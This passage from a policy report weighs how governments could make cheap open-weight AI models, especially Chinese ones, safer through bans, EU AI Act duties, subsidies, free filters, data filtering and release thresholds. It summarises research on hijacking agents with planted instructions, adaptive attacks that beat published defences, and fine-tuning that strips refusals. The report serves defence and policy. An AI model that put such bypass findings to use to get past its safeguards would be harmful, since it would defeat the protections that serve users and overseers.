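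Critics of restrictions also point to the cost. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who warn of higher prices for American companies and consumers. Based on Menlo's averages, if Chinese models process 17% of US companies' tokens at $0.13 per million, moving all of that work to closed models at $0.70 would raise the companies' total bill by roughly 16%. The increase would be smaller if some of the work moved to cheap American models instead, and far larger for firms like Lindy that rely on Chinese models for most of their work.

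A ban can't recall weights that have already been downloaded. This is a strong objection if the aim is to stop criminals, but a much weaker one if the aim is to change the ordinary safety defaults of products, because most hosts would obey the law. Lindy would have to change models, and its customers would get the new model's defaults.

Whether those customers would be safer depends on which models replace the Chinese ones. AsiaOne names Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as American open-weight models. NIST lists no CAISI assessment of any of the three. If the US government banned Chinese models before testing these, it could make thousands of firms pay to switch without knowing whether their new models were any harder to manipulate.

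### Making countries choose

The United States has also tried to influence which AI models other countries use. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about the risks of models distilled from American ones, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*.

By August the US State Department had drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they couldn't join both Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing supplies of AI models, chips and minerals, and China's rival framework. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, had joined both. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) attributes the plan to the White House, but Reuters, which broke the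 story, names the State Department. The draft was undated, and by early December there was no public sign that anyone had sent it.

The letter, if the department sends it, concerns which groups a government joins, not which models its companies run. A country could leave China's framework while its hospitals kept using Qwen. The letter might also backfire. According to The Next Web, the China analyst Rui Ma argued that the world would see one side using supply chains as a weapon while the other promoted open technology.

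That contrast matters most in poorer countries. Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that Chinese open-weight models appeal to developing countries because they are cheaper and give them more control over their own systems. A Kenyan company that uses Qwen through an American host gets whatever filters that host provides. If Washington barred American hosts from offering Qwen to anyone, the company could pay more for an American model or move to Alibaba's cloud, where it would use the same weights but send its customers' data to a Chinese company.

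## Changing defaults at the source

Safeguards built into a model's weights apply even where rules for hosts and buyers don't, such as when a Kenyan company moves to Alibaba's cloud. Governments could improve these safeguards by regulating developers, paying for safer models, making safety work cheaper or agreeing on when developers should withhold weights. But most firms will adopt a safer model only if it costs about as much as its rivals.

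### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on anyone who supplies the EU market with a general-purpose AI model. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counts uploading a model to a public download site as supplying the market, even if the model is free. The developer remains responsible even when another company runs the site, so the duties for Kimi fall on Moonshot, not Hugging Face.

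Most of the duties are paperwork that doesn't make a model harder to manipulate. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative.

The safety duties cover only models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced ones. Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses by attacking them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

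A cheap model can fall well below that threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it cheap to run and also keeps it out of the strictest category. Kimi K3 is several times larger and may well exceed the threshold.

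The Commission can also add a model to the category because many people use it. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Companies that download a model don't have to register with anyone, so this test will also undercount the users of open-weight models.

A developer loses the open-source exemption if its licence demands a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. K3 would probably not qualify, because Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement. But a developer may verify users or forbid dangerous uses for safety and keep the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

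Developers could try to avoid the law by writing licences that exclude the EU. If Moonshot clearly excluded it, a company that built K3 into a product for European hospitals would become the model's provider. It would have to give regulators documents about a model it hadn't trained. That would make a cheap model expensive in Europe and give buyers a reason to prefer a developer that complies.

### When a modifier takes on duties

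A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For DeepSeek V3, that means training on more than about 4.9 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tunes V3 on 100 million tokens uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, so it normally wouldn't become the provider, even though fine-tuning on that scale can badly weaken a model's refusals.

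Cursor may be one of the few companies above the Commission's threshold. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, or about nine times the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and it may change its approach. A short safety test before and after fine-tuning would catch more of the cases that matter, though thousands of small developers would have to run it.

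### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Alibaba, with annual revenue above $130 billion, could be fined up to about $4 billion.

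Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply with a recall by switching off a service, but recalling an open-weight model could remove it only from European hosts, not from private machines.

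The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. By late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No action against a Chinese developer seems to have become public.

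*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply. Its list of signatories does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or Meta. Developers may comply in other ways, and most of the evidence goes to regulators in private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the four Chinese companies meets its duties. Models released before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came later, so they get no grace period.

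Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) suggests that these developers are caught between two governments, because expanding in Europe could lead Beijing to restrict the export of their best weights. It also reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. Alibaba therefore has European business to protect, which gives the Commission more influence over it than over a developer that only publishes weights.

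### Would the American bills reach Chinese weights?

By early December, three bills to regulate the most advanced models were before the US Congress or in draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would be the strictest on releases, requiring approval first. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. A Senate draft from September also included a power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

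It is unclear how far any of these powers would extend to weights published in China. A US regulator can't stop Moonshot from uploading weights in Beijing, but it could stop Hugging Face and Fireworks from distributing them if the law covered distributors as well as developers. People could still get them from Alibaba's ModelScope. Cheap models might also fall outside the law because they are less capable than the ones Congress has in mind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't need frontier abilities to become the most used model on OpenRouter.

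An approval rule that bound only American developers could make matters worse. They would have to wait for test results before releasing open-weight models, while Chinese models stayed on sale, and firms that wanted cheap weights would have even less reason to choose a tested model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes a safe harbour for American open weights, which would give developers legal protection if they met certain conditions. Requiring them to publish jailbreak and hijacking results as one of those conditions would give them a reason to run the tests. Without that requirement, the safe harbour would make American models more common without making them safer.

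### Paying for a safer competitor

Nathan Lambert started the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 after a run of strong Chinese releases. The campaign called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each to train open models. That month, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' data and code as well as their weights. European programmes have been smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, and Swiss public universities released a fully open model called Apertus that September. By comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot raised $2 billion in one month in 2026.

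In September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

American models can spread quickly when they are good for their size. In data from Lambert and Brand, GPT-OSS 120B still had 20 times as many downloads after six months as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. By the same measure, Nemotron 3 Super's multiple fell from 19 after two weeks to 11 after two months.

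These multiples exaggerate the American advantage over the Chinese leaders. DeepSeek V3.2 fell short of its target, but it was competing with a group of larger and mostly more popular models. GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, compared with 16 million for DeepSeek V3.2, which was about four months younger. Some Chinese models also spread quickly, including GLM-5, which reached 20 times its group's benchmark after a month.

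The newer American developers remain far behind Qwen in downloads. By March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million, Ai2 14.8 million and IBM 8.6 million. All the new American entrants together had about 56 million, against Qwen's 942 million. Downloads haven't brought American models much business either. Menlo found that no American family had more than Llama's 7% of US companies' spending on open-weight models.

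Price probably isn't holding them back. When GPT-OSS 120B launched in August 2025, large American hosts sold it for about $0.15 per million input tokens, and a year later DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14. But by then GPT-OSS was an old model, and buyers care more about performance than price. A funding programme would have to pay for a new model every few months. Because an American model isn't automatically safe, the programme would also have to fund safety work explicitly.

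### What a subsidy would cost

A government could instead pay part of the bill for using a safer model. The subsidy per million tokens that makes the two models equally cheap for a finished task is:

subsidy = safer model's price − cheaper model's price × (cheaper model's tokens per task ÷ safer model's tokens per task)

Suppose the safer model costs $0.20 per million tokens and the cheaper one $0.13, the average for open-weight models in Menlo's survey.

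| Tokens the safer model needs per task | Subsidy per million tokens |
|---|---|
| A third fewer | $0.005 |
| The same | $0.07 |
| 25% more | $0.096 |

The more tokens the safer model wastes, the larger the subsidy it needs, so a programme like this would reward inefficient models.

Moving firms to closed models would cost far more. The gap between Menlo's average prices is $0.57 per million tokens. If Chinese models handle 89% of the 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens that Menlo estimates US companies use each month, covering that gap would cost about $1.5 billion a month, or $18 billion a year.

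Paying for training is much cheaper because a developer trains a model once, however many people use it. The $152 million for Ai2, spread over a year of those same tokens, comes to half a cent per million tokens. Paying for training also wouldn't raise the price of using the model. Hosts compete to run the same free weights, so their prices depend on the cost of running the model, not on what someone spent to make it refuse phishing requests. Two open-weight models of the same size and design should therefore cost about the same to use, even if one had a large safety budget.

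The cheapest option may be to repair the Chinese models that firms already use. No single firm has much reason to pay for that, so it would probably need public funding. Microsoft successfully retrained R1, but few people seem to use its version. A repair programme would need to fix each model within weeks of its release and persuade hosts to offer the repaired version by default.

### Free filters and training data

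Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba all publish safeguard models that a host can use as a filter instead of building its own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes its rules as ordinary text, so a host can change them without retraining the model. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples can still do better on a difficult risk.

Small filters add little to the cost of running a model, which depends roughly on how many parameters the model uses for each token. A filter with 8 billion parameters adds about 22% to the cost of a model that uses 37 billion, if both read the same text, and a filter with 0.6 billion adds less than 2%. The added share can be even smaller for an agent, because the agent may reread its whole record at every step, while the filter needs to check each new email only once.

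Meta tested free defences against agent hijacking in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). Without them, planted instructions succeeded in 17.6% of attempts. A small filter cut the success rate to 7.5% with almost no loss of useful work. Adding a large model that checked whether the agent was still pursuing its user's goal cut the rate to 1.75%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. The checking model also costs much more to run than the filter.

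Such results hold up badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed attacks against twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. A free filter would still be a real improvement for a firm that has none, since many attackers only copy what they find online.

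Developers can also use free training data to improve the model itself. Ai2's WildJailbreak contains 262,000 examples, including disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The harmless examples matter commercially because they teach a model not to refuse honest customers' requests. Data like this would save a small developer much of the cost of inventing attacks, though anyone can study a public dataset to find attacks it doesn't cover.

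### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring it out again. Developers can instead keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and did about as well on unrelated tasks.

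Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and adds nothing to the cost of running the model, so it wouldn't make a cheap model noticeably more expensive. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 already recommends something similar for sensitive weapons data, and OpenAI filtered some of this material for GPT-OSS.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as an agent with a search tool might. The experiment used small models, and a much larger one might work out the missing facts from the facts it did learn. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. Removing everything that helps a model write a convincing fake bank email would also make it bad at writing ordinary emails. Filtering out knowledge also doesn't stop an assistant from following a stranger's instructions.

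Other researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by retraining. A 2024 method called TAR appeared to survive hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but later that year *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. For dangerous biological knowledge, data filtering is more promising.

### Agreeing on when to hold weights back

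Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, and 01.AI joined later, according to MLex (2025). In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that include testing for dangerous behaviour. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese and Western companies' promises overlap enough to offer an informal route to basic international rules.

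The Seoul commitments are easy to sign because each company chooses its own thresholds, but this also makes the thresholds hard to compare. A common threshold would need a common test, and the choice of test could determine which models exceed it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos, as Baptista and Chen report. If the threshold for holding back weights were "as capable as Mythos", GLM-5.3 would be over it on the first test and well under it on the second.

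A better threshold would measure what an attacker could do and at what cost. For example, developers might agree to delay releasing a model's weights if it can write working exploits for known browser flaws for less than $1,000. They would have to also test a version with its refusals removed, since criminals will make one. The length of the delay could depend on how long software makers need to fix the flaws the model finds.

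Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can hold back a model for a few weeks without losing much. It would lose a lot in a long delay, because a rival that hadn't signed the agreement could win the customers and the derivative models. Buyers couldn't download the safer model yet, even if its price wouldn't stop them from choosing it. An agreement that left out even one strong open-weight developer would therefore be hard to keep.

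Governments are some way from such an agreement. Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries signed up. The EU backs the idea, but the Trump administration opposes such international rules, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 and offers open models as an "international public good". Backers of the two bodies could agree on a test for exploits without agreeing on political content, so a narrow deal on weapons and hacking seems more likely than a general one.

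### Defaults that countries set for themselves

An American model that replaced Qwen in Kenya would still have defaults that Kenyans hadn't chosen. Americans object when a Chinese law professor hopes that models will spread Chinese rules abroad, but a subsidised American model could spread American rules in the same way. China and the United States are competing partly for leverage over countries that come to depend on them, as Lim and Wen point out. Europeans experienced this dependence in June 2026, when US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, according to Huxiu.

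The objection is strongest for political and cultural questions, because countries reasonably differ on what a model should say about religion, elections or a disputed border. Hardly anyone wants an assistant that forwards passwords to strangers, so a shared standard for resisting hijacking would impose little on anyone. The same is true of a standard for refusing to help with biological weapons. Refusals in security work fall in between, because a country with few security experts may want a model that writes exploits for its defenders.

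Countries could accept common tests for the first kind of risk and set the rest themselves. AI Singapore already adapts other developers' models to Southeast Asian languages, and the Swiss universities built Apertus from scratch. For a poorer country, a filter that follows written rules is a more realistic start. But even a free filter reflects its developer's choices. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which covers false claims about government actions and historical events, so a host that used it unchanged could block claims that Alibaba considers false.

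Local control doesn't guarantee better defaults. A government that can remove Beijing's account of Tiananmen can also add its own account of last year's election. Publishing the rules would at least let citizens see what their government had changed, which they can't do when a model leaves something out. Written rules also last longer than retraining, because a ministry that switches from Qwen to another model can keep its filter but would have to repeat the retraining.
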